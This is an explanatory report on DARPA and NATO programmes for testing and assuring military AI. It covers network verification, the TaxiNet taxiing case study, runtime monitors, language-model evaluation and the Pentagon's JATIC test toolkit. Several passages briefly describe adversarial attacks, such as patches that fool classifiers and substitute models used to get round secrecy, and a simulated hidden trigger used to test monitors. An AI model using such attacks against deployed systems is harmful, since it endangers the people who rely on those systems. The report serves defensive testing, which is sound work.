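Anyone can read the cases in ATLAS, but MITRE also runs protected channels for organisations that don't want to report publicly. The NATO journal will be free to read, but authors must get clearance from their own authorities before publishing, so papers about weaknesses in equipment now in service are the least likely to appear.

SABER is far more closed than GARD, whose tools anyone can download for free. Everyone at SABER's exercises needs a US clearance at the secret level or higher, and each lead contractor must be an American organisation with at least three cleared US citizens in key management posts. DARPA must also approve any publication in advance.

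The secrecy is easy to defend, but it prevents outside researchers from checking whether the government team chose fair conditions or interpreted the scores correctly. DARPA could probably publish some details safely, such as the number of runs and how much the results varied with the attackers' knowledge, without describing any attacks.

The intended users DARPA named for SABER's results include the Pentagon's operational test office, an army office for simulation and training, and US Cyber Command, but no NATO body. Because of the restriction, a Canadian or Dutch ministry that bought the same drone would need US permission to learn how the red team had beaten it, or would have to repeat the tests at its own expense.

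## How does each try to show that a learning system is safe to use?

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded tools that prove limited facts about a neural network, search for its failures in simulation and take over when it goes wrong. The programme's best-documented test case, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, still failed its centreline test in about 14% of simulated runs after researchers retrained it. DARPA has since started programmes to seek stronger guarantees for language models and for systems that combine several kinds of AI. A task group in NATO's STO is working on a common way to assess language models and is due to finish in January 2028.

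### Evidence that needs renewing

Civil aviation authorities expect engineers to specify a component's correct behaviour completely, and verify it, before the component enters service. Collins Aerospace, which worked on Assured Autonomy, points out that military aircraft buyers refer to the same process. A network that finds the centre of a runway in a photograph can't meet that standard, because nobody can write down what every photograph of a runway looks like.

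Continual assurance, the programme's answer, treats the safety evidence as provisional. The tools that DARPA funded fit into a chain of five steps:

1. Formal verification proves that a component meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range.
2. A search in simulation looks for conditions in which the whole vehicle fails.
3. A runtime monitor checks, while the vehicle operates, whether the evidence still applies.
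4. A safe fallback, such as braking, takes over if it doesn't.
5. An assurance case connects all this evidence to the claim that the vehicle is safe enough for its job.

### A proof about two neurons

A tiny network is enough to show how the proofs work. Its input, *x*, is an aircraft's distance to the right of the centreline in metres. Its output, *y*, is the number of degrees it steers to the left. In between are two neurons:

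- *h*₁ = max(0, 3*x*)
- *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 2)

The output is *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. The "max" means that a neuron outputs zero instead of a negative number. The aircraft must steer left whenever it is 1 to 3 metres to the right, so *y* must be above zero for every *x* from 1 to 3.

Testing the network at 1, 2 and 3 metres gives 3, 4 and 5 degrees, but leaves every distance in between untested. Interval verification passes the whole range through the network at once. As *x* goes from 1 to 3, *h*₁ goes from 3 to 9 and *h*₂ from 0 to 4. The output is *h*₁ − *h*₂, so it can't be lower than 3 − 4 = −1 or higher than 9 − 0 = 9.

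This bound is correct but useless, because it includes −1, which would steer the aircraft away from the centreline. The network never outputs −1, because *h*₁ is 3 only when the aircraft is at 1 metre and *h*₂ is 4 only when it is at 3 metres. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this connection between the neurons. The true output in this range is *x* + 2, which is between 3 and 5 degrees.

Cutting the range in half solves the problem.

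| Range of *x* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9 | 0 to 4 | −1 to 9 |
| 1 to 2 | 3 to 6 | 0 to 2 | 1 to 6 |
| 2 to 3 | 6 to 9 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 7 |

The output is above zero in both halves, which proves that the network meets the requirement. But if the software halved the range of each input once, it would have to check more than a million pieces for a network with 20 inputs, and a network that processes photographs has thousands of inputs.

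Extra layers also loosen the bounds. If each layer has two neurons that calculate *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, and the ranges for *a* and *b* are equally wide and so narrow that no bound ever reaches zero, then two layers in a row give 2*a* and 2*b*. The true ranges are therefore twice as wide as the original ones. Interval arithmetic doubles the width at each layer, so its ranges are four times as wide as the original ones. After ten layers the calculated range is 32 times as wide as the true range, and after 24 it is about 4,000 times as wide.

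Better tools track how neurons depend on each other, but this takes more computing. An exact tool has to consider whether each neuron is on or off, and 300 neurons have about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking such networks exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Its software could still verify properties of collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, because it ruled out most combinations early.

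### What the tools could prove

DARPA partly funded Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Cofer (2023), who led the Collins team, presented results from using it on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Marabou confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found an unintended case in which the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Random testing could easily miss a fault that occurs at one exact distance.

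Networks that process raw sensor data are much harder to verify than a collision-avoidance network, which takes only a few numbers, such as distance and speed. In *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (2020), Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, another of the programme's teams, tried to verify a small racing car that steered by lidar. The best tools could handle only about 40 laser beams, while a typical scan had 1,081.

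The certificates that GARD's researchers developed against altered pictures have a related limit. They cover only small changes to one photograph at a time, but the camera on an aircraft drifting across a runway takes a different photograph every moment.

### The aircraft that steered itself

Boeing built TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system, as a test problem for Assured Autonomy. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway. A neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and a hand-written program turns these estimates into steering. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

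In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for conditions in which TaxiNet failed. Boeing gave the Berkeley researchers the network but at first didn't tell them which images it was trained on, so they couldn't guess its gaps. They used VerifAI, a toolkit developed in the programme, to vary the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle, and ran each case for 30 seconds in a flight simulator.

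VerifAI doesn't just record a pass or a fail. For the 1.5-metre rule, its score is

ρ = the smallest value of (1.5 − distance from the centreline) during the run.

An aircraft that never strays more than 0.9 metres scores 0.6, and one that strays 2.1 metres scores −0.6. Search software can use these scores to move towards conditions in which the aircraft does worse, instead of relying on chance to find a failure.

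In the main experiment, failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, and it had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway completely in 9%.

Some of the poor results were easy to explain. The light was too dim in the early morning, and about 1,450 metres along the test runway, another runway crossed it and hid its markings. The poor results on clear afternoons were harder to explain because the pictures were bright and sharp. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it. When they turned shadows off in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared.

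The researchers also repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every run then succeeded, so all the failures came from the network rather than the steering program.

Retraining helped a lot:

| Version of TaxiNet | Met the centreline test | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on pictures from randomly varied conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
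| Retrained on conditions spread more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra pictures of the crossing and the runway's start | 86% | 0.5% |

The researchers deliberately chose difficult starting positions, so these aren't accident rates. They still wrote that a 14% failure rate was "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a prototype nobody planned to put into service.

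The version with the best overall score did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers added pictures of the crossing to the training data of a network they had already retrained, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fixing one fault can create others, which is a good reason to treat the earlier evidence as out of date after every retraining.

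The search also has gaps. The simulator seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25%, so the search did not test TaxiNet in light rain.

### Can anyone prove that TaxiNet is safe?

TaxiNet's network has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), and takes a photograph as input. It is difficult to prove anything about the network directly, but researchers have found three ways around this.

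One approach is to leave the network out of the proof. *Assumption Generation* starts from the steering program and a simplified model of the aircraft, and works out which sequences of the network's estimates would keep the aircraft safe. Any network whose estimates stay within those limits is acceptable. A runtime monitor can also check for violations of these limits, so the proof is still useful if the network sometimes breaks them.

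Another approach is to replace the camera with something mathematically simpler. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a second network to produce a plausible runway picture for any position of the aircraft. They joined the two networks, which left only a few inputs to check, and proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and move towards its centre. The proof holds only for pictures the second network can produce, so if that network never learned to draw the aircraft's shadow, the proof doesn't cover conditions where the shadow is visible.

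A third approach gives up certainty and accepts a probability. *SAVER* (2024) presents a toolbox that runs a system many times with random disturbances and calculates what the results guarantee statistically. One of its methods uses a standard inequality, under which a sample of

*n* = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs is enough to estimate a probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong. About 1,060 runs give an answer to within five percentage points at 99% confidence, however many layers the network has. The number of runs quickly becomes impractical for rare accidents, though. An error of at most one in 10,000 would require about 265 million.

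*SAVER* applied the toolbox to TaxiNet with noisy pictures. The aircraft started 5 metres off the centreline and taxied for 100 metres, and the researchers couldn't confirm that it had at least a 90% chance of finishing within 1 metre of the line. The result is still useful to an engineer, who now knows that the system needs a better network, a cleaner picture or a looser requirement.

### Monitors and safe fallbacks

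If nobody can prove that the network is always right, the next best option is to detect its errors. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests at the end of the programme's first 18 months. On a small aircraft, a monitor detected an obstacle during taxiing and the aircraft steered around it. When something obscured or disturbed the camera's picture, the monitor stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace put a simulated defect into a learned component of Boeing's taxiing system and showed that its own monitor would intervene.

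The HRL team's monitor on a light army vehicle measured how far the vehicle's behaviour had moved from the mathematical model used in the proofs. This is useful because a proof about a model gives little assurance about a vehicle that no longer behaves like it. The team also verified some properties of the software that separated lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles. A third group tested an undersea vehicle that inspected equipment on the seabed without a map. DARPA reported that the vehicle saved a good deal of time and energy, and that HRL's lidar method clearly beat an ordinary one, but gave no figures for either.

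It also gave no count of false alarms, which matter a lot for a monitor. A monitor that checks ten pictures a second makes 300 checks in a 30-second taxi run. If it wrongly rejects one picture in a thousand and its mistakes are independent, about a quarter of all safe runs would end in an unnecessary stop. Designers can require several rejections in a row before stopping, but the monitor then reacts later.

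A monitor that reacts late can be as bad as one that doesn't react at all. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres a second, 10 degrees off course. If the monitor takes one second to react and the brakes then slow the aircraft by 1 metre per second every second, it travels another 17.5 metres and drifts about 3 metres sideways, twice Boeing's limit, even though the monitor and the brakes both worked.

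A monitor also helps less if it tends to fail when the network does. If the network fails in one run in 100 and the monitor catches 95% of failures, one run in 2,000 ends in an uncaught failure. But engineers may have measured the 95% using failures they introduced themselves. If the monitor was trained on the same images as the network, a shadow could mislead both, and the monitor could catch a much smaller share of real failures.

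### Joining the evidence together

An assurance case for TaxiNet might begin with the claim that the aircraft won't leave the runway. That claim would rest on narrower ones: that the steering program works if the position estimate is accurate to within half a metre, that the estimate is that accurate in daylight and away from crossings, that the monitor detects other conditions, and that the brakes stop the aircraft in time. Each would be supported by a proof, a set of simulations or a test on a real runway.

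Collins Aerospace wrote the narrower claims as contracts. A contract states what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, so software can check that one component's guarantees match the next one's assumptions. For example, the steering program's contract would list an assumption that the network's error is at most 0.5 metres. If engineers retrained the network and its error rose to 0.7 metres, the software could report that the case no longer held, and the engineers wouldn't have to reread hundreds of pages to find the step that failed.

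This part of continual assurance comes closest to a procedure a safety authority could follow. However, the software can only check that the pieces fit together. A person still has to decide whether 4,000 simulated runs are enough and whether the simulator resembles the real runway.

After the first phase, the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said the tools needed more work before they could enter service. The remaining tasks included covering more hazards and making the methods withstand changes in the environment.

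### A proof covers only what somebody wrote down

The main objection is that accidents come from properties engineers didn't think to prove. Boeing's requirement covered only distance from the centreline, so an aircraft could meet it and still run into a fuel truck parked on the line. It didn't cover shadows either, because no one knew they were a problem.

Supporters of the programme can reply that it used monitors and assurance cases as well as proofs for this reason. The test aircraft had an obstacle detector, so a truck on the centreline might have triggered a safe response. An assurance case must state its assumptions, so a reviewer can ask about drizzle or a tow vehicle before the aircraft moves.

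The reply is partly right. A monitor that flags unusual pictures will probably detect mud on the lens. But it may miss the aircraft's shadow, which appears every sunny afternoon, or a runway crossing, which is a normal part of an airfield, and the network can be badly wrong about ordinary pictures like these. A monitor that compares the camera's estimate with satellite positioning would do better because it checks the answer instead of the picture, though an enemy can jam the satellite signal.

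The available fallbacks vary even more from system to system. An aircraft on a taxiway can stop, and a drone at high altitude can usually circle or fly home, but a system that defends a ship against missiles cannot safely do nothing. The case for monitors is therefore strongest for slow vehicles on friendly ground, where DARPA's teams tested them.

US defence officials seem to take a similar view of proofs. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a Pentagon guidebook on testing during development, describes formal methods as a complement to physical testing.

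### AIQ and the trouble with quizzes

TaxiNet did one task, and its main requirement could be stated as a single number, whereas a language model can attempt thousands of tasks. Its developers often don't know how well it will do at one they haven't tried. DARPA's *AIQ*, the page for the Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme, criticises current tests of AI systems for being quizzes designed like those for people. A model that answers a question correctly may fail when somebody rewords it, so a good score is weak evidence of how well the model will do real work.

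DARPA invited proposals in June 2024. The hypothesis in DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) is that mathematics, together with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. The call for proposals set out three levels:

| Level | Question for researchers |
|---|---|
| Specific problems | How will the model do on a question close to one it has already answered? |
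| Classes of problems | How will it do on a whole kind of task, or on a combination of tasks? |
| Natural classes | Which design of model suits a given kind of task? |

The call suggests several mathematical tools, including Lipschitz continuity, which limits how much a model's output can change as its input changes. If a model scores *s* on one question, and its score can change by at most *K* per unit of distance between questions, it must score at least *s* − *K* × *d* on a question at distance *d*. With a score of 0.9, a *K* of 2 and a distance of 0.1, the model must score at least 0.7 on the new question. With a *K* of 50, the minimum is −4.1, which is useless as a guarantee. Large networks tend to have large values of *K* for much the same reason that their interval bounds are loose, and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two questions.

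DARPA also wants to know when capabilities appear. Some researchers had reported abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as models grew, which the call attributes to poor scoring. If a model must get five digits right to answer a sum, and its accuracy on each digit rises steadily from 60% to 90%, its share of completely correct answers jumps from about 8% to 59%. Counting correct digits instead would reveal the gradual improvement.

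As in GARD, DARPA separated the people who make the claims from those who check them. Mathematicians develop prediction methods, and other teams test them on large models. For specific problems, the researchers hide some test results, predict them from the rest, and must come within 5% of the true value. If a model's true score is 80%, a prediction between 76% and 84% passes. The target is much stricter for weak models, because a prediction for a true score of 10% can be off by only half a percentage point.

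Accuracy on average doesn't guarantee accuracy in every case. A method could come within 5% on almost every test and be badly wrong on the one that resembles a real mission. The programme's mathematical teams are also supposed to state the limits of their predictions, and those limits would be more useful to a commander than the 5% figure.

Kitware won $3.7 million to do some of the checking. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes MAGNET, a toolkit that tests the mathematicians' predictions on large datasets and creates deliberately hard problems unlike those in the datasets. An "evaluation card" records what a developer claims for a system and under what conditions, much like the contracts in Assured Autonomy. Kitware's December 2025 announcement describes the design of these tests but gives no results. AIQ has two 18-month phases, and DARPA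 told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025, which would take the programme into 2028.

The call proposed testing on openly available models such as Llama and Phi-2, which were far behind the best models by 2026. Kitware plans to use current models. A model's age matters less if a theorem applies to every model of a certain design, but finding such theorems is the hardest of the three levels.

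### CLARA puts the rules inside

CLARA, which DARPA announced in February 2026, takes a different approach. Automated reasoning, an older branch of AI, draws conclusions from written rules, and a person can check every step. It is precise but hard to apply to photographs or ordinary language. Machine learning can handle both but offers little assurance. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), industry usually adds a reasoning program to a finished language model, which gives only limited protection.

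In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, the programme manager, Grosof (2026), uses the example of a rule against attacking a target too close to a school bus. Usually, a model picks a target and a separate program checks it against the rule. CLARA's hypothesis is that a system will be more reliable, and its answers possible to prove, if logic is part of how the model learns and reaches its answers.

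DeepProbLog, an existing system that Grosof cites, shows how this can work. A neural network reads handwritten digits, and a rule adds them up. The network might give a 90% chance that the first digit is a 1 and an 80% chance that the second is a 2. If no other likely pair adds up to 3, the chance that the sum is 3 is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Because the rule links the sum to the digits, training the system on the correct sum, 3, raises the probabilities that the network gives to 1 and 2 for those digits, even though nobody labelled them.

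A proof of the answer would show that 1 plus 2 makes 3, but not that the first digit was a 1. Similarly, in the school bus example, the system can prove that it followed the rule given its estimate of the bus's location, but it can't prove that it recognised the bus. The earlier objection therefore still applies in a different form, because the logic's conclusions are only as reliable as the network's perception.

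In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), an applicant asked how anyone could give guarantees when a model's probabilities may be wrong, and how certain a system should be before it allows an attack near a school bus. DARPA answered that the system should also report how reliable its probabilities are, for instance as a range. It didn't name a threshold, which is for commanders and lawyers to decide, but someone will have to write one into the rules.

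Speed is another obstacle. A complete table of probabilities for 600 yes-or-no statements would have 2⁶⁰⁰ entries, more than anyone could ever store. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, 60 tables of 1,024 entries are enough, for a total of 61,440. Real statements seldom split into independent groups like this. Fog, for example, affects every statement about what a drone can see. DARPA accepts that learning the right groups from data is one of the programme's challenges, but rejects an applicant's suggestion that this would bring back the original problem.

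Grosof sets these main targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of AI combined | At least one of learning and one of reasoning | At least two of learning and one of reasoning |
| Errors | No more than the best existing system | No more than the best existing system |
| Proof | Every answer fully verifiable | Every answer fully verifiable |
| Computing time | Manageable growth when answering | Manageable growth when answering and training |
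| Training data | No target | Less than existing systems need |

"Manageable" here means that the time grows as a polynomial, such as the square of the input's size, instead of doubling with every added fact. Independent evaluators check the results and run two hackathons in which each team solves a problem with everyone's tools. An applicant worried that teams would tailor their methods to the hackathons. DARPA replied that the hackathons make up only part of one of six measures, and that most of the others use problems the teams choose themselves. Letting teams choose avoids that tailoring but risks making their results impossible to compare, as happened in XAI, where teams also chose their own problems.

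The strongest figures on Grosof's slides come from a 2015 pilot that checked bank transactions against a US financial regulation. The rule-based system was about 1,000 times faster than the largely manual process and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. However, lawyers had already written that regulation as rules, and nobody has written such rules for recognising a missile launcher.

CLARA is a small programme. Military Aerospace's *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* gives a limit of $2 million per project, for 15 months of work and an optional nine more. DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026, so the first phase should end around September 2027.

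### NATO's common yardstick

NATO's closest counterpart to AIQ is SAS-SCI-207, a task group on language models for military use. It followed an exploratory team that ran from December 2023 to December 2024, according to *SAS-HFM-ET-FM*, a record kept by Belgium's Royal Military Academy (RMA). The task group began in January 2025. RMA's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207* lists its aims: to evaluate current models, create a repeatable way to compare them that works in every NATO country, study one military use in depth, and find out what allies need in order to work on such models together.

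The group wants allies to be able to run the same test and get comparable answers, whereas AIQ is looking for theorems. Comparable tests would be valuable even without theorems, since a model might summarise an English report well and an Estonian one badly, and a single overall score would hide the difference. National experts are well placed to write such tests and judge the answers in their own languages. But the group can't offer the assurance about untested tasks that AIQ is trying to provide.

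"Repeatable" is the most important word in the group's plan, because a good test procedure can remain useful after the first models it ranks have been replaced. The group's recorded aims don't include pass marks, so a ministry would still have to decide what score was good enough.

The STO also held a specialists' meeting on generative AI, IST-HFM-225, in Wachtberg, Germany, in March 2025. Messier 42, a company that presented its work there, published one public account, *Rethinking Trust* (2025). The company proposed dividing the security of military AI into five parts: the model, the running system, the data, the supply chain and governance. It also warned that a model could combine routine reports that look harmless and reveal preparations for an operation. An assessor could use the five parts as a checklist, but the company sells in this market and reported no test of its framework.

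A second meeting followed at the same place in March 2026. According to RMA's *NATO STO IST-238 Research Specialists' Meeting on "Military Applications of Generative AI"*, the meeting was meant to share knowledge and help start new research, and the slides were to go on the STO's website.

It is harder to find an STO task group that mainly verifies or certifies vehicles that steer themselves. The STO planned an exploratory team for 2025–2026 on monitoring and controlling the responsible development of military AI, and a task group for 2026–2029 on AI agents that protect allied networks. Both subjects differ from deciding whether an aircraft like Boeing's may taxi at an allied base.

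Such work is needed because European civil aviation law doesn't cover military aircraft, so each country's own authority decides whether they are safe to fly. ED-324, the civil industry's planned standard for machine learning in aircraft, will at first cover only models that stop learning before they enter service, so it leaves out the changing systems that continual assurance was meant for. A shared NATO format for assurance cases could let one country's authority reuse another's evidence and repeat only the parts that depend on its own runways, weather and rules.

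## Did the results change how armed forces test and use AI?

The Pentagon now offers people who test military AI models a toolkit that includes software from two DARPA programmes, XAI and GARD. American testers would otherwise have had to find or build these tools themselves. Public accounts of the toolkit include no example of a weapon, vehicle or command system that works differently as a result. The public evidence for NATO's STO is mostly about plans, such as a 2023 plan to use two exploratory teams' findings in the alliance's AI strategy.

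### What remains when the work ends

The STO produces reports and proceedings, most of which require a login. DARPA's teams produce papers, datasets and software, and anyone can download what GARD and XAI released, though some of these tools have been maintained better than others.

GARD helped develop the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library of attacks and defences. pepy.tech's page of download statistics, *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, showed 1.9 million downloads by June 2026, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days. These include downloads by automated systems that reinstall the library whenever they run a test. Nineteen projects that each reinstalled it 50 times a day would account for the whole month's downloads, so download counts are a poor measure of how many people use ART.

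New versions of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox have become rarer. The release-tracking page *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* on releasealert.dev lists 67 versions, on average about one every five weeks. In June 2026, the newest version was still the one from July 2025.

That version also has a security flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The flaw is in the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. This part opens model files in a format that can contain program code, so a dishonest supplier could hide code in a model and have it run on the tester's computer. Testers who never use that part avoid this flaw, but opening other people's models is a large part of a military tester's job.

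Armory, GARD's testbed, ended with the programme. According to Two Six Labs' *armory-library*, the developers stopped work on the original and replaced it with a more flexible version. They were still changing the replacement in July 2025, but it had attracted little interest. Users of GitHub, which hosts both, had bookmarked it 18 times, compared with 183 for the original, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library* and its entry for the older software.

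| What remains | Who can open it | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| ART | Anyone | No new version between July 2025 and June 2026 |
| Original Armory | Anyone, but meant only for GARD's teams | Development has stopped |
| Armory's replacement | Anyone | Developers still active in July 2025 |
| XAI Toolkit | Anyone | Kitware still offered it in July 2026 |
| STO technical reports | Mostly people in member and partner countries with a login | None needed, though the contents can go out of date |

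### Into the Pentagon's test toolkit

GARD's tools reached the US military through the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the defence department set up in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. In March 2024 Matt Turek of DARPA said CDAO had received some of the tools and could adapt them to military needs, as DefenseScoop reported in *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*.

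CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides from the month before, already lists ART, Armory and the XAI Toolkit among 11 tools in the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). JATIC is a programme that supplies test software to the whole department. CDAO saw a gap between researchers, who had the methods, and the offices that buy equipment, which wanted AI but lacked expertise. It hoped to get testers with no background in machine learning 80 to 90% of the way to a good test.

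Research software needed a good deal of work before testers could use it. IBM packaged the most essential parts of ART as HEART, with quality checks, guides and a version for people who write little code (IBM Research, *Introduction to HEART*). Kitware built the first XAI Toolkit in a one-year project that followed DARPA's programme. It then won a $1.7 million defence contract for test software and announced another, worth $2.2 million, for a second phase of JATIC (Kitware, 2024). The second contract also covers a toolkit, developed from work for a US intelligence agency, that simulates how real sensors and conditions degrade images.

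The JATIC tools share a common format for models, datasets and scores, so each model and each tool needs only one adapter. Connecting ten models to 11 tools takes 21 adapters, whereas without a common format it could need 110, one for each pairing.

OpenTeams' *Checkmaite Documentation* describes a program designed to combine all the JATIC tools in one interface. A tester could load the drone's classifier and a set of labelled photographs, measure the classifier's normal accuracy, and then run HEART's attacks. The tester might then blur or darken the photographs with Kitware's other toolkit and use saliency maps to see which parts of the images influenced the classifier when it failed. According to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* (2024), the company was still exploring this last combination. After each retraining, the tester could repeat these tests and compare the results.

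XAI's planners designed explanations for operators, but testers may get more out of them, as developers seem to have done during the programme.

JATIC covers only a small part of testing, however. CDAO divides the subject into four levels:

- the model by itself
- the model inside a larger system
- the people who work with it
- the complete system on realistic missions against a realistic enemy.

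JATIC covers only model-level testing, and it began with software that classifies images or finds objects in them. CDAO chose this level because the same model tests suit many missions, while tests at later levels require knowledge of each mission. A JATIC test might show that a printed patch fools the drone's classifier, but not whether an analyst would notice the mistake or a second sensor would catch it. CDAO listed the lack of tools for testing under operationally realistic conditions among its main problems.

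### Has any system in service changed?

Turek did not name any system in service that had benefited from GARD. In November 2024 Kitware still described wider use in operational settings as a goal. IBM Research's *DoD Tutorial* explains HEART through a fictional story about Amelia, a tester on a drone project who discovers the software.

In mid-2026, the *Analytic Tools* page on CDAO's website listed more than 17,000 users for GAMECHANGER, a search engine for defence policy documents, but gave no number for JATIC. JATIC has a much smaller potential audience, so a low figure wouldn't necessarily mean failure, but even a list of ten programmes that had used it would be better evidence of its use than a description of its mission.

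The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nothing changed. If a tester found that a patch could hide a tank from a drone already in service, the defence department would have good reason to keep the weakness and the fix secret. An office could also reject a poor model after testing it with the toolkit, which would be a success that changed no fielded system.

The Pentagon's test rules have changed and now cover topics that DARPA studied. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), on testing during development, includes runtime assurance, the subject of Assured Autonomy, and adversarial testing, the subject of GARD.

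There is circumstantial evidence connecting the manual to DARPA's research. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which issued the manual, knew about both programmes. It had described GARD and its public tools on its website, and in a May 2022 notice it described Assured Autonomy and reported that commercial and military design software was expected to incorporate the programme's tools. But runtime monitors and adversarial tests were also well known outside DARPA, so the office could have learned about them elsewhere.

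Outside advice to the US Air Force shows that GARD's defences were far from enough on their own. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that the service would have to depend on cyber security to keep attackers from reaching its data or querying its models. GARD began from the warning that attackers can get round secrecy by building a substitute model. The two positions are compatible, because denying access makes an attack harder, though not impossible. If GARD had produced a general defence by then, the report would probably have given it more weight.

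The same study recommended a test that resembles Assured Autonomy's approach. Testers use a simulated hidden trigger to make a model fail, then check that the monitor detects the failure.

A reorganisation may now help DARPA's work reach the people who test equipment more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the department moved CDAO under its research and engineering chief in August 2025. The Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* places DARPA and CDAO in one group under that official, who is also the chief technology officer.

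But it has become harder for outsiders to see what CDAO does. The office became the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order on terminology, and its head has said that existing programmes will continue without interruption. Vincent (2026), however, reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that its new website names only its two top officials. Spokespeople wouldn't confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI software for command and intelligence. The office therefore seems unlikely to publish which programmes use a much less prominent set of test tools.

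### DARPA's record of passing on results

There is no reliable figure for how often DARPA's programmes end up in military use, at least for the years that Congress's auditors examined most closely. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), looked at 150 programmes completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014 but couldn't calculate a rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) describes one project that was listed as "follow-on development" but that GAO counted as a failure to transition because its funding had ended.

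GAO also studied ten randomly chosen programmes to see what made transition more likely. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a subject of lasting interest to DARPA. Both were usually present from the start. GARD's and XAI's test tools did well on both factors. CDAO reported widespread interest in shared test software, and DARPA returned to both programmes' subjects in AI Forge.

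There was plenty of demand for a model that nobody could fool, but GARD couldn't deliver one. It did have a testbed and a library of attacks, which CDAO put in its toolkit. DARPA's funding thus had its clearest practical effect through tools that expose weaknesses, while defences remain largely a research problem.

GAO found that DARPA treated transition as secondary to inventing new technology. Programme managers were responsible for transition but received little training in it, and the agency's regular reviews didn't consistently examine their plans. GAO recommended better reviews, more training and wider release of technical data. The defence department disagreed, saying DARPA already discussed transition throughout each programme and tailored its training to each one. GAO eventually closed all three recommendations as not implemented. However, DARPA had moved its transition staff closer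 to its director by 2018, and GARD published its tools anyway, so the older findings may be too critical of recent programmes.

Even a good transition rate would not have answered the most important question, which is whether anybody used the technology afterwards. In 2013 GAO reviewed other US defence programmes meant to move technology into use. The programmes reported success rates above 70% on average, but about a quarter of the projects went to organisations such as test centres for more development, and most programmes didn't follow a technology after handing it over. GARD's handover to CDAO was of this kind. It could have been counted as a success as soon as the software arrived, even if nobody later ran it.

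### Why NATO's influence is harder to trace

NATO planned to draw on both of the STO's 2023 exploratory teams when it updated its AI strategy. The team on speeding up AI adoption, led by Eric Bloedorn and Diane Kotras of MITRE, worked from MITRE's method for judging whether an organisation is ready for AI. According to Trifiletti, the method begins with questions about whether the organisation has policies for using AI, data, trained staff and money for maintenance. NATO groups could use the answers to compare themselves with each other.

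NATO published its revised strategy in July 2024, and the public summary calls for an alliance-wide system for testing AI. The teams were studying the same subject, but that doesn't show that their work led to the proposal, because NATO also had advice from its own staff, member governments and companies, many of whom wanted better testing.

A stronger sign of influence would be a NATO standard, a national test procedure or a defence ministry's policy that cites an STO report on trustworthy AI. No such citation is known, but this is weak evidence that the research had no influence, because many military standards and test procedures are closed to the public. A contract can also require a supplier to report a detector's accuracy for each type of missile without mentioning the research that suggested the requirement.

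The STO's work has also had less time to affect practice. DARPA's GARD and XAI programs finished years ago, while the STO's task groups on adversarial attacks and on comparing language models are still working. A standard that draws on their work would take even longer.

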